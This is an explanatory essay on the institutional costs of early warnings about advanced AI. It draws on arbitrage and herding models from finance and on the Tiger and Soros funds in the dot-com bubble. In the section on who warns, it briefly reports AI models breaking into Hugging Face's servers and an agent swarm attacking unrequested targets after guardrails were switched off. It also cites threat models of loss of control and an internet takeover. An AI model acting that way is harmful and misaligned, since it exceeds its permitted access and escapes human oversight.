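# What premature warnings about advanced AI cost the institutions that issue them

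## What is a premature warning, and what can it cost?

Some organisations warn that advanced artificial intelligence could do grave harm, up to the extinction of humanity. Most of that harm, if it comes at all, lies in the future, and nobody knows how far off. But donors, ministers, journalists and voters usually judge a warning, and whoever gave it, within months or a few years. A premature warning is one that its audience judges before the event it describes has happened and before anyone can rule it out. The term refers to the timing of the judgement, so a premature warning may be well founded or baseless.

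The gap is the time between a warning and the outcome that would show whether it was right, and it can last longer than a career. The British mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans (ABC News, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026). Seventy-five years later, the prediction is still unresolved. Vindication is the point at which events show the audience that a warning was sound, and an institution that hopes to see it has to survive until then.

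Investors face a version of this problem, since they can be right that a price is wrong and still go broke before it corrects. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) attributes this to the fact that experts usually invest other people's money, and the owners can see the losses but cannot tell whether the expert is right. A charity that depends on grants while it waits for events to prove it right is in a similar position, though the comparison is imperfect.

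### Who warns, and of what

A safety organisation is any body that issues warnings about advanced AI as part of its work, but these bodies have little else in common. Some are advocacy charities, such as the Center for AI Safety, whose one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, signed by many experts, calls for the world to treat that risk as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Others are research institutes, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. Evaluators such as METR need access from AI companies to test models and investigate incidents. Governments also run institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which supplies the secretariat for an international scientific report on AI risk. Singapore convened the researchers behind *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

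AI companies also warn about the technology they sell. In September 2026, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling for the industry to slow down. Days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that AI's developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10 percent. A senior Pentagon official dismissed Coxon's warning as a "doom loop".

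Who issues a warning affects how much an audience believes it from the start. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race he wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Coxon seems to have foreseen this objection. He told an interviewer that he had left two months before his equity would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation.

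*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the dangers of AI into three groups. Malicious use covers fraud, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions range from bad advice to loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks include lost jobs and a weakening of people's ability to decide for themselves. There is much more evidence for some of these dangers than for others. Criminals already use AI in attacks, but Bengio and colleagues judged from evidence up to December 2025 that existing systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control, though they were improving in relevant areas.

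In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Amodei described a swarm of AI agents attacking targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. According to ABC News, some observers noted that people had switched off some of the guardrails beforehand. The incident did little damage. Informed people can disagree for years about whether it was a preview of worse attacks or a laboratory accident, and institutions have to keep paying the people who issue warnings during that time.

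Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early or leave society exposed if they wait for proof. A safety organisation faces much the same choice about when to speak, but its own survival is also at stake.

### Five warnings that look alike

While nothing has happened, an audience can easily take any of five quite different things for the same failure.

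A warning may be early, meaning that the danger is real but arrives later than the audience expected. Shleifer and Vishny use an invented example from the bond market to show how someone can be right and still lose money. A contract to deliver German government bonds on a fixed date sells for 240,000 marks in London, and an identical one sells for 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader buys the cheaper contract and sells the more expensive one, because the two prices must meet by the delivery date. If the Frankfurt price first climbs to 250,000, the exchange immediately demands 5,000 marks from him. If he does not have the cash, he must close the trade at a loss before the prices meet.

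People can also call a warning premature because it proposed a remedy too soon. Amodei, who was proposing a slowdown himself when he wrote this, said that the 2023 proposal to pause AI development "made little sense back then" because the models of the day were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones.

A warning may be wrong. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines in that decade killed far fewer. Better harvests don't excuse the error, because Ehrlich had said that no crash programme could prevent the deaths.

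Many AI warnings can't yet be called right or wrong because the outcome is still open. The Center for AI Safety's statement has no date or probability, so it is hard to refute, and for the same reason hard to vindicate unless a catastrophe happens. Amodei's worry about the internet is easier to check because its window runs from March to September 2027. But he wrote only that a swarm "could be capable" of the takeover by then, so the absence of a takeover would not quite show that he was mistaken.

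A warning is hard to judge afterwards if people acted on it. In the 1990s engineers warned that computers which stored years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Companies and governments spent years repairing their software, the day passed with only minor faults, and many people concluded that the alarm had been a hoax. Defenders of the effort credit the repairs, while sceptics reply that countries which had spent little, including Italy, came through about as well. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the size of the risk from AI depends on what developers and governments choose to do, and is not a throw of "grim cosmic dice". If that is right, those who warn about AI should expect more disputes like this one, because a warning that changes those choices can prevent the event that would have proved it sound.

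The last case is a warning that gives a low probability to an event that then does not occur. In February 2025 NASA put the chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would strike Earth in 2032 at about 3 percent, and within days new observations brought the figure close to zero. Three percent was the right estimate on the evidence NASA had, and an event with a 3 percent chance usually does not happen. Faulting NASA for the warning would be outcome bias, which means judging a decision by its result rather than by what was known at the time.

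Hubinger's estimate has the same structure. "More than 10 percent" within a decade is compatible with a chance of nearly 90 percent that humanity is still here in 2036, so survival would be only weak evidence against his estimate. People tend to drop such numbers when they repeat a warning. *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (Davila Montenegro, 2026) objects to people repeating Coxon's claim that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade as if it were a predicted date. If 2030 passes without a catastrophe, some people will wrongly remember that Coxon set a deadline.

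Even an audience that remembers the number correctly may resent the warning. A commenter on the online essay *how much should the ideal person cry wolf* observed that a shepherd may think a wolf is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, while his neighbours think it is only ten times as bad. If the chance of a wolf is one in fifty, shouting is justified by the shepherd's values but not by his neighbours', so they have reason to be annoyed.

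How much a year without disaster should count against someone who warned of one depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance that the event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. It also depends on the warner's timelines, meaning their estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Three years without a disaster should count more against someone who expected it within two years than against someone who expected it within thirty.

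### Three costs

Audiences do not usually work through all this. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 to high expectations, and many users found it disappointing. David Sacks, then the Trump administration's lead official on AI, declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" ("doomer" is the usual nickname for people who warn of AI catastrophe). A White House colleague, Sriram Krishnan, called the notion of imminent human-level AI "effectively proven wrong". Both remarks appear in *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, an introduction to interviews for *MIT Technology Review*. One disappointing product could not rule out a danger that most of those warning of it placed years away. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the interviewees, said the case "isn't about imminence". But the officials had already reached their judgement, and they had influence over policy.

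Capital flight happens when supporters withdraw money, staff or access during the gap. The most damaging loss depends on the organisation. For a charity it may be grants, while an evaluator with plenty of money can still be left without work if companies stop giving it access. The danger is greatest under performance-based funding, which depends on recent visible results, whatever the organisation's prospects. An organisation can withstand capital flight better if it has a long runway, which is the time it can keep going on its reserves and expected income. A lock-up, a contract term common in hedge funds, also helps by stopping backers from withdrawing money for a set time.

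Credibility loss means that an audience gives less weight to an institution's next warning. One cause is the false-alarm effect, in which people respond less to a warning because nothing followed earlier ones. But an ignored warning is poor evidence of credibility loss. PreventionWeb's *Why don't people always act on early warnings?* describes the floods in Somalia in late 2023. Nearly all the people researchers questioned in two cities had received warnings and found them clear and timely, but most did not act on them. Some distrusted the source, but others lacked the means to move, feared for their safety if they left, or thought that forecasting the weather interfered with God's will. Showing credibility loss requires evidence that the same audience gives less weight to the same source than it once did.

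The loss can also fall on bystanders. Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's claims, feared in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that premature claims about human-level AI would leave the public in "a boy-who-cried wolf situation" when the real thing arrived. Amodei (2026), writing from inside the industry, made the related complaint in *The Adolescence of Technology* that some of the least sensible voices had risen to the top in 2023 and 2024 and provoked a backlash, and that by 2026 politicians had turned to AI's opportunities just as the real danger was coming closer. Both men blame others, and neither measures the loss. Still, it is plausible that a minister who has tired of one safety organisation does not carefully distinguish it from the next.

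Forced capitulation means giving up or softening a position because of pressure rather than new evidence about the danger. From outside, it can look just like honest revision. Most of the people interviewed for *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* said their timelines had lengthened slightly over the previous year. This was honest revision if slower progress persuaded them and capitulation if the mockery did, but an observer who sees only the new timelines cannot tell which. Pressure can also have an effect in advance. Shleifer and Vishny note that traders who fear a forced exit place smaller bets to begin with, and an organisation that fears ridicule can likewise publish a milder warning than it believes is justified, or none.

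Each of these losses can lead to the others. Donors who cannot assess the technical case rely on the opinions of the press and officials, so an organisation that loses standing also loses money. With less money it produces weaker research, which gives the next audience a better reason to ignore it. It may then soften its position to keep its remaining donors, but critics treat the change as an admission of error and its most committed supporters leave in disgust. This sequence is not inevitable, since a charity with one patient backer could be ridiculed for ten years and still pay its staff on time.

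### How far the comparison with finance goes

| In finance | In warnings about AI | Where the two differ |
|---|---|---|
| Investor | Donor, or another funder such as a ministry | Investors want the predicted event to happen; donors usually hope it will not |
| Trading position | Public claim about a danger | A trader can halve a position in a minute; a public claim stays on the record |
| Paper loss | Quiet year | An exchange puts a figure on the loss and demands cash; no one can price a quiet year |
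| Payout | Vindication | Vindication need not bring any money, and may never come |

The first row matters more than it may seem to, because a quiet year, unlike an investor's paper loss, is not always bad news. It may mean that the organisation was wrong, lucky or early, or that its work succeeded. A donor who cuts funding because the year was quiet could be punishing the organisation for succeeding.

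Shleifer and Vishny's model also assumes that the expert knows the true value of the asset and that the price is certain to reach it by a fixed date. These assumptions don't carry over to warnings about AI, because no one who issues them has that kind of knowledge. The model can show how an institution might fail despite being right, but it can't show whether a particular failing institution is right. A mistaken organisation that is losing its donors will find the model just as consoling as one that is right.

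The comparison with a trader is weakest when it comes to rewards. A trader who is right makes money if he can hold his position long enough. Someone who warns of extinction is never vindicated, because if it happens, nobody survives to acknowledge the warning, and if people prevent it, the world looks much as it would have if the warning had been false. Warnings about lesser dangers can be vindicated. After a takeover of the internet, for example, many people would still be able to remember who had predicted it.

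The closest a warning about extinction can come to being vindicated is for partial evidence to persuade people who are hard to dismiss. This happened to some extent in September 2026, when Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI standards centre, said that he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. But partial evidence can also make people less responsive to warnings. *The Lemoine Effect*, a page on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes early signs of trouble so small and unimpressive that they left researchers "inoculated against concern". If people respond this way, they may get used to each new sign as it appears, and no single sign will settle the argument in the warner's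 favour.

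## Why do investors who are right run out of money?

Many economists have argued that a badly wrong price can't last long in a financial market. Anyone who knows the asset's true value will buy when it is too cheap or sell when it is too expensive, and this trading, called arbitrage, pushes the price toward the true value. The argument works if the people who know the true value have unlimited money, or if there are so many of them that each needs to bet only a little. Shleifer and Vishny objected that in practice a few specialists do the arbitrage with other people's money, and that these backers are most likely to withdraw when the price is furthest from the true value.

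### One fund and three periods

Shleifer and Vishny made the point with a small model of a single asset, whose true value, V, the fund knows and its backers do not. The model has three periods, and everyone learns V in the third, so the price is certain to reach V then. The fund is right from the start, and its only problem is lasting until the third period.

Until then the price depends partly on traders who are too pessimistic. Their pessimism in the first period has the size S1, which means that together they spend only V − S1 on the asset. The fund has F1 in total and spends D1 of it. Exactly one unit of the asset exists, so its price equals the total amount that people spend on it:

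p1 = V − S1 + D1

In the second period the pessimists may come to their senses, and then the price goes straight to V. But their pessimism may instead deepen to S2. That makes the asset an even better bargain, and the fund puts all the money it has left, F2, into it:

p2 = V − S2 + F2

How much it has left depends on its losses and on its backers:

F2 = F1 − a·D1·(1 − p2/p1)

The expression in brackets is the proportion by which the price has fallen. Multiplying it by D1 gives the fund's trading loss. The number a measures how strongly the money the fund manages responds to that loss. If a is 1, the fund bears the loss and its backers neither add nor withdraw money. If a is greater than 1, the backers withdraw money, and if a is 0, they replace the whole loss.

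In the paper's worked example, V is 1, the fund starts with 0.2, S1 is 0.3 and S2 is 0.4. The value of a is 1.2, so for every pound the fund loses, its backers withdraw another 20 pence. The fund invests everything at once, which makes the first price 1 − 0.3 + 0.2, or 0.90. If pessimism then deepens, the price and the fund's money depend on each other, so the two equations have to be solved together. The price falls to 0.7636 and the fund's money to 0.1636. The fund therefore shrinks by 0.036, of which about 0.030 is trading loss and only about 0.006 is withdrawals.

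That small withdrawal turns the fund from a buyer into a seller. The fund bought 0.222 units of the asset at the first price, 0.90. At the second price, 0.7636, it can afford only 0.214 units with the money it has left, so it has to sell the difference. It is selling when its prospects are best, since an investor who buys at 0.7636 will make 31 percent by the third period, compared with 11 percent for one who buys at 0.90.

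The sale also pushes the price down further. If the pessimists spent another 0.01 less, the price would fall by nearly 0.014, because the fall would shrink the fund, which would then spend less too.

In this example, though, the fund survives. When the price reaches V, it has 0.214, a little more than it started with. The fund would be ruined only if its backers reacted more strongly. The table shows what happens for several values of a when pessimism deepens. The row for a = 1.2 is the paper's example, and the others come from the same equations, again with the fund investing everything at the start.

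| a | Price in period 2 | Fund's money in period 2 | What the fund does | Fund's money in period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.200 | Buys more | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.771 | 0.171 | Holds | 0.222 |
| 1.2 | 0.764 | 0.164 | Sells 4% of its holding | 0.214 |
| 2 | 0.720 | 0.120 | Sells 25% | 0.167 |
| 3 | 0.600 | 0 | Sells everything | 0 |

The fund is equally right in every row. It makes a 25% profit if its backers are patient, but runs out of money before the price recovers if they are very nervous.

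### Keeping something in reserve

A fund that foresees this can hold some cash back. Whether it should depends on q, the chance that pessimism deepens before it lifts. If the price recovers at once, cash earns nothing, while money in the asset earns 11 percent. If the price falls first, the fund can use its cash to buy at 0.7636 and earn 31 percent. These two considerations balance at a threshold, q*, which Shleifer and Vishny give as 0.35. The fund invests everything unless q is above that threshold.

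When q is 0.5, for example, the fund invests 0.1743 of its 0.2. If the worst happens, it has 0.1766 left, compared with 0.1636 for a fund that invested everything. But when q is between 0.35 and 0.39, the fund's cash reserve is so small that it still has to sell in the second period.

Caution also makes the market price less accurate. The first price is 0.8743 instead of 0.90, which is further from the true value, because the only trader who knows that value is buying less. A safety organisation that saves part of its income for lean years makes the same tradeoff. It can do less research and campaigning now, when it might have changed some minds.

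### Why sensible backers withdraw

The backers in this model are sensible people who see a loss and have to work out what caused it. It may have been random, the manager may have been unlucky because other traders became more pessimistic, or he may be bad at his job. The backers can't check by examining his strategy, because it is hard to understand and he keeps parts of it secret so that rivals can't copy it.

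Suppose that half of all managers are skilled, that a skilled manager has a bad year 30 percent of the time, and that an unskilled one has a bad year 60 percent of the time. After one bad year, the chance that a manager is skilled drops from a half to a third, and after two it drops to a fifth. A backer who moves to a new manager, who has a one-in-two chance of being skilled, is making a reasonable choice. But a third of the managers dropped after one bad year are skilled, and some of those will have been holding the right asset.

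How strongly backers should react to a loss depends on how much managers differ in ability. If they differ widely, a loss is good evidence of incompetence. If everyone knew that all managers were equally able, a loss caused by other people's pessimism would be a reason to invest more, because the asset would be cheaper and the manager just as good. Shleifer and Vishny therefore expect backers to leave a young fund sooner than one with a long record. This should let older funds earn more over the years, because they still have money when the best bargains appear.

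A manager who is sure of himself could try to prove it by offering to work for almost nothing unless he succeeds. But an incompetent manager can make the same offer and hope for a lucky year. A contract that punished failure heavily would deter the incompetent manager, but the law limits what backers can recover from a manager who loses their money. A confident manager may also be unable to afford the offer after a large loss, which is when he most needs to make it.

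### Doubts about the model

Shleifer and Vishny raise several objections to their own argument. Backers may be slow to react, so a fund can survive a moderate fall if the price recovers before they do. A fund with several unrelated investments is unlikely to lose on all of them at once. Some funds lock up their backers' money for one to three years. And investors whose money doesn't depend on recent results might buy, which would raise the price and rescue everyone else.

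Shleifer and Vishny (1997) answer that these protections tend to fail in extreme conditions. Lenders usually want their money back as soon as the collateral falls to about the value of the debt, whatever the backers have agreed to. Outsiders with fresh money often lack the expertise to tell a bargain from a bad investment, and by the time a price is very wrong, most specialists have already invested all they had. Managers may also sell before anyone forces them to, because they fear a larger withdrawal later or because repeated losses have made them doubt their strategy. The answer on lock-ups is now dated. Shleifer and Vishny thought them uncommon because backers don't like to be stuck with a bad manager, but *Hedge funds, long-term opportunities, and optimal lockups* (Linnainmaa and Moreira, 2018) reports that many hedge funds now impose them.

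The result also depends on how prices recover. If the price moves part of the way back towards V before the end, the fund shows a gain, and backers who chase recent results give it more money, which speeds up the correction. For a safety organisation, partial vindication would quickly bring in money from the same funders who would have left if its warnings had stayed unconfirmed for longer.

There is some direct evidence that withdrawals force funds to sell too cheaply. *Limits of Arbitrage* (Gromb and Vayanos, 2010), a survey of the theory, describes a study by Coval and Stafford of the mutual funds that lost the most money to withdrawals in each quarter. The shares these funds sold most heavily fell 7.9 percent, relative to what standard measures would predict, over that quarter and the one before, then regained 6.1 percent in the following year. The rebound suggests that the shares had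 become too cheap, as the model predicts, but it doesn't show that the funds had been wise to buy them. Gromb and Vayanos think the withdrawals probably came from investors who had lost confidence in the managers, and some of those managers may well have deserved to lose their clients.

### Waiting for others to act

Shleifer and Vishny's funds fail to correct the price because they don't have enough money. Abreu and Brunnermeier (2002), in *Synchronization risk and delayed arbitrage*, show that a wrong price can last even when informed traders do have enough money. In their model, the price of an overvalued share falls only when a certain proportion of the informed traders are betting against it. Until then, other people buy whatever the informed traders sell, without suspecting that the price is wrong. The informed traders discover the error one after another, and none of them knows whether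 he was among the first or the last.

Betting against a share costs money for as long as the bet lasts, because the trader has to borrow the share, often for a fee, and tie up cash as security. A trader who is the first to notice that a share is overpriced may pay for a long time before enough others join him, so he waits, and the others wait for the same reason. Abreu and Brunnermeier use the term "synchronisation risk" for the danger of acting too long before one's peers. This risk can keep the price wrong even when every informed trader knows about the error and knows that the others know too.

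The waiting eventually ends, because anyone who waits too long misses the profit. It lasts longer when bets are expensive to hold or traders find out at widely different times, and ends sooner when the error is large. As a result, traders have little reason to act on important information that everyone else is ignoring, which Abreu and Brunnermeier call "sleepy news".

Traders who know that prices are too high in a bubble have a further reason to wait. They can still make money while prices rise, and whoever sells just before the crash makes the most. *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) mentions that during the internet boom the Tiger fund stayed out and lost its business, while the manager of George Soros's Quantum fund stayed in too long. In the paper's model, a minor piece of news can set off a crash even if it contains little that informed traders didn't know, because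 they all see it at the same moment and each can expect the others to sell.

People who privately worry about AI may be in a similar position. A researcher might be willing to speak out alongside twenty colleagues but not know that all twenty feel the same, and she could lose standing or access by speaking alone. An event that everyone notices could then prompt many warnings at once. The warnings from Coxon, Amodei and Christiano in 2026 came within weeks of one another, not long after the break-in at Hugging Face. The theory fits that sequence, but so does the simpler explanation that each of them was responding to the same evidence. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, call this "spurious herding" and warn that it may be impossible to distinguish from real imitation.

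If synchronisation risk holds back warnings, the delay could be longer than in finance. A trader eventually acts because he fears losing his profit if he moves last, but an official who expresses concern only after everyone else has done so loses very little.

### Being wrong in company

A manager may also copy others to protect his career. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) argued that managers who care about their reputations will sometimes imitate one another and ignore their own information.

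In the model, as Bikhchandani and Sharma describe it, two managers consider the same investment, one after the other. Each may be able or incompetent, and neither the managers nor their employers know which. An able manager receives useful but imperfect information, while an incompetent one receives only noise. If both managers are able, they receive the same information, so they are both wrong when it is misleading. The first manager acts on his information, and the second copies that decision whatever his own information suggests.

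A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose half of all managers are able, an able manager's information is right 80 percent of the time, and an incompetent manager's is right half the time. Suppose also that the employer believes each manager has followed his own information. If both managers turn out to be wrong, the chance that the second is able falls only from 50 percent to 46 percent, because two able managers could easily have been misled together. If only the second manager is wrong, it falls to 13 percent.

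Success also improves a manager's reputation less when he stands alone. If both managers are right, the chance that the second is able rises to 65 percent. If he is right and the first is wrong, it rises only to 53 percent, because two able managers never disagree, so disagreement counts against both. With these numbers, succeeding alone is still slightly better for a manager's reputation than failing along with the other, although John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1936 that it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally.

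Now suppose the second manager's information contradicts the first manager's decision. He can't tell which of them is right, so he should treat the chances as even. On average, he can expect the employer to put the chance that he is an able manager at about 56 percent if he copies the first manager and 33 percent if he dissents.

In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, a comment on the original paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that managers can herd even if able managers make their mistakes independently. Herding only requires that opinion already leans one way. Once the first manager has invested, the investment looks more likely to succeed, and a second manager who wants to seem able does best to back the more likely outcome. The same incentive can discourage experts from warning of an improbable disaster. If informed opinion puts the chance of a catastrophe within five years at 5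 percent, and an expert privately thinks it is 20 percent, she is still more likely to look right if she predicts that there will be no catastrophe. She may do so even if she believes that a 20 percent chance justifies urgent action.

An established name offers some protection. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* presents a model in which decision-makers with high reputations are less likely to herd, because they trust their own information more and can better withstand a bad outcome. Shleifer and Vishny likewise expect backers to be more patient with older funds. This suggests that people who already have a reputation are best placed to give an unpopular warning early, although they also have more of it to lose.

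Economists have developed the theory of herding further than they have tested it. When Bikhchandani and Sharma reviewed the evidence, most studies measured whether investors bought and sold the same things at the same time, without establishing why. The theory explains how a correct dissenter could end up alone, but it is weak evidence that any particular person or institution stays silent out of fear for their reputation.

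### Managers who stop thinking about the long run

Linnainmaa and Moreira study managers who change their strategy to keep their backers. In their model, one trade loses a little money in ordinary times and makes a lot in a crash. A skilled manager knows the trade is worth making. An unskilled one has unknowingly taken the opposite side, and attributes the steady income to his own talent. Until a crash comes, the skilled manager looks worse than he is and the unskilled one looks better than he is. A safety organisation has much the same difficulty in a quiet year.

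The backers can see each manager's returns but not his trades. A skilled manager who fears dismissal will therefore cut back on the long-term trade to improve this year's returns. Because the backers know that skilled managers do this, they have more reason to take a poor year as a sign of incompetence, and they become quicker to dismiss a manager after one. He then has to cut back even more. Both sides are behaving sensibly, but the manager may eventually give up the long-term trade altogether.

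Linnainmaa and Moreira chose their model's numbers to resemble those of real hedge funds. In the model, a skilled manager whose backers are about to leave could earn an expected 16.25 percent a year if he ignored appearances. He instead chooses trades with an expected return of 3.75 percent because they raise his chance of lasting the year from 24 percent to 33 percent. Even when backers start out thinking a manager is as likely to be skilled as unskilled, 13 percent of skilled managers lose their funds in the first year, despite adjusting their trades to please the backers.

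The backers lose too. In the model, they withdraw when they think the chance that a manager is skilled has fallen below 28 percent. If managers could promise to ignore short-term results, and backers could hold them to it, the backers would gain by staying until the chance fell to 19 percent. Lock-ups only partly solve the problem. Even with the best possible lock-up, the average manager gives up almost 1.5 percentage points of return a year to protect his reputation.

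All these figures come from a model, and real managers may sacrifice more or less. But Linnainmaa and Moreira say the mechanism applies wherever a backer is unsure of someone's ability and that person can look better now by doing worse later. A research charity that must renew its grant every year fits this description. It has a reason to choose projects that will produce a publication before the next application, even if it believes slower work on a more distant danger matters more. This could happen without anyone telling the charity to change course, and without the charity saying anything it thought untrue.

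Pressure can also make a manager reckless. In *Outsized Arbitrage*, Makarov (2020) considers a manager who trades in a market so thin that his own purchases raise the price. When his investment loses value, he can buy more of it, which props up the price and reassures his backers. But a bigger holding gives him more to defend, so he has to keep buying and may end up paying more than the asset is worth. Makarov compares this with the "London Whale", a JPMorgan Chase trader whose enormous position lost $6.2 billion. Similarly, an organisation that warns about AI might respond to each quiet year with a more alarming claim to keep its supporters' attention, until it is defending a claim its evidence never justified.

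### When the model fits a charity

Shleifer and Vishny's model applies to a charity that warns about AI only if the charity can lose funding during the gap. A charity with an endowment or a new ten-year grant can lose its supporters' confidence without much immediate harm. The charity must also spend nearly everything it receives, just as the fund in the model invests all its money at the start.

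This applies only to funders who can't judge the case for themselves. Many donors can't, but some large foundations employ people who know the technical arguments about AI as well as the charity's own staff do. Such a foundation can assess whether the danger has changed, so it doesn't need to infer the charity's competence from the year's events.

For the comparison to hold, funders must also treat a quiet year as a bad result. Trading losses made up more than four-fifths of the money the fund lost in the worked example. A charity has no trading losses, so its whole loss has to come from its funders' reaction, and they may not react if they judge it by the quality of its reports or its influence on legislation. But a donor who loses faith in a charity can stop giving altogether, while the backers in the worked example withdrew only a fifth as much as the fund had lost in trading.

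Finally, there must be nobody else ready to step in. All the funds in the model hold the same asset, so they lose their backers at the same time and can't rescue one another. Safety organisations face the same risk to the extent that they share a message and a small circle of donors. If opinion turned against the message, they would all need money at once, and it would have to come from people who had not supported the cause before, when it looked least attractive.

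If all these conditions hold, an organisation's grants should shrink after a quiet or embarrassing year even when its work is as good as before. The cuts should be deepest for young organisations, because their funders have the shortest record to judge them by.

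## Have correct contrarians really failed before they were proved right?

The technology bubble of the late 1990s is a good test of the theory because its outcome is known. The most expensive shares on Nasdaq, the American exchange where many technology companies trade, roughly quadrupled in the two years to March 2000, then lost more than half of that gain by the end of the year. Investors who thought them overpriced in 1999 were right. In *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004) examined what hedge funds, among the best-informed investors, did in the meantime.

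### Most funds joined in

American law requires institutions that manage more than $100 million to report their larger shareholdings every quarter. Brunnermeier and Nagel used these reports to follow 53 hedge fund managers from 1998 to 2000. They took the names from lists published before 1998, so that the study would include managers who later failed. They defined technology shares as the fifth of Nasdaq shares with the highest prices relative to the companies' sales.

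At the peak in March 2000, these shares made up 31 percent of the managers' combined share portfolio, compared with 21 percent of the whole market. The managers bought most aggressively in the third quarter of 1999, raising the proportion from 16 to 29 percent. The shares almost doubled over the next five months.

The reports leave out short positions, which are bets that a price will fall. A manager could therefore have owned technology shares while secretly betting a larger sum against them. Brunnermeier and Nagel checked for this by estimating how the funds' monthly returns moved with the market and with technology shares:

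fund's return = α + β × (market return) + γ × (technology return − market return)

For an index of funds run by the five largest managers, γ was 0.17, meaning the funds gained an extra 0.17 percentage points for each point by which technology beat the market. If hidden bets had cancelled out their technology shares, γ would have been about zero, and if the bets had been larger than the holdings, it would have been negative. Many funds did hold short positions, but mainly to protect themselves against a fall in the whole market.

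Only funds that specialised in short selling had a negative γ, and even they did not single out technology until after July 1999. One database of 746 hedge funds contained 12 of these specialist funds.

The managers probably knew that the prices were too high. They tended to sell each technology share before it collapsed, and a portfolio that copied their technology holdings beat similar shares by about 4.5 percent a quarter. They showed no such skill with other kinds of share. Brunnermeier and Nagel acknowledge that twelve quarters of data give them little power to tell skill from luck. But an informal poll also suggests that investment professionals thought prices were too high. Grantham (2012), in *How to survive betting against the bull*, recalled asking about 1,100 of them in 1998 and 1999 whether share prices would return to a more normal multiple of earnings. Only seven thought they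 would not, and all agreed that such a return would mean a major fall in the market. Most of their employers were meanwhile telling clients not to worry.

Few of the people who saw the danger in this bubble fought it, so few went broke doing so. A count of failed contrarians would leave out everyone who kept quiet.

### Tiger and Soros

Julian Robertson's Tiger Management looked for shares that were cheap relative to earnings, and in 1999 it sold almost all its technology holdings. Brunnermeier and Nagel estimate that its Jaguar fund was betting against the sector overall. By December 1999, Robertson's fund had lost 22.5 percent for the year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tale of 2 Investors Reflects Split in Market*.

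In October Tiger had lengthened the time clients had to wait for their money from three months to six. Clients still withdrew about a quarter of Jaguar's assets in the last three months of the year. On 30 March 2000 Robertson announced that he was closing all his funds. In his closing letter, reprinted in A Letter Day's *Letter #78* (2023), he called the technology boom "a Ponzi pyramid destined for collapse" but admitted that he could not predict when the market would turn. The Nasdaq had already peaked on 10 March, and by 17 April it had fallen by as much as 37 percent.

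Tiger's clients did withdraw their money, but they had reasons to leave besides Robertson's view of technology. *Tiger Management closes* (Karchmer, 2000) traced the fund's decline to 1998, when it lost $2 billion betting against the Japanese yen. Fortune (2022) also reported that the yen loss drove investors away. Tiger's biggest shareholding, the airline group US Airways, then fell 37 percent in 1999. A client could have agreed with Robertson about technology and still doubted his judgement.

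Robertson's letter allows a rough comparison with Shleifer and Vishny's withdrawal model. Tiger's assets fell from $21 billion to about $6 billion, and client withdrawals made up $7.7 billion of the drop. Clients therefore withdrew about a dollar for every dollar the funds lost, which corresponds to a value of about 2 for a, the model's measure of how strongly backers react. In the model, a fund whose backers react this strongly has to sell a quarter of its holding but survives until the price recovers. Tiger still had about $6 billion when Robertson closed it, so he could perhaps have carried on with a smaller firm, but he told clients he would not risk their money in a market he did not understand.

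Robertson prospered after his firm closed. Delevingne (2015) reported in *Julian Robertson's second dalliance with investors disappoints* that Robertson's personal fortune grew from about $1.5 billion in 2000 to $3.4 billion, partly because he financed new funds run by his former analysts.

George Soros's firm started with a similar opinion but ended up buying technology shares. According to The Irrelevant Investor, a financial blog, Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran Soros's Quantum Fund, bet $200 million against technology shares in early 1999. He gave up a few months later after losing $600 million. In the third quarter, the firm raised its technology holdings from under 20 percent of its reported portfolio to about 60 percent. Quantum finished the year up 35 percent and attracted new money.

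Then the bubble burst. *Soros Revamps Quantum as Druckenmiller, Roditi Resign* (Burton, 2000) reported that Quantum had lost 22 percent by late April, when Druckenmiller left. Soros (2000) told shareholders in a letter that the fund would take less risk and no longer aim for such high returns.

Charlie Munger, vice chairman of Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway, regarded this as capitulation. The World Socialist Web Site (2000) quoted him saying Soros "wasn't comfortable watching others make money in technology stocks". But Druckenmiller may have decided that the shares, though overpriced, would keep rising for some months, and if so he was right. The firm's portfolio is consistent with either explanation.

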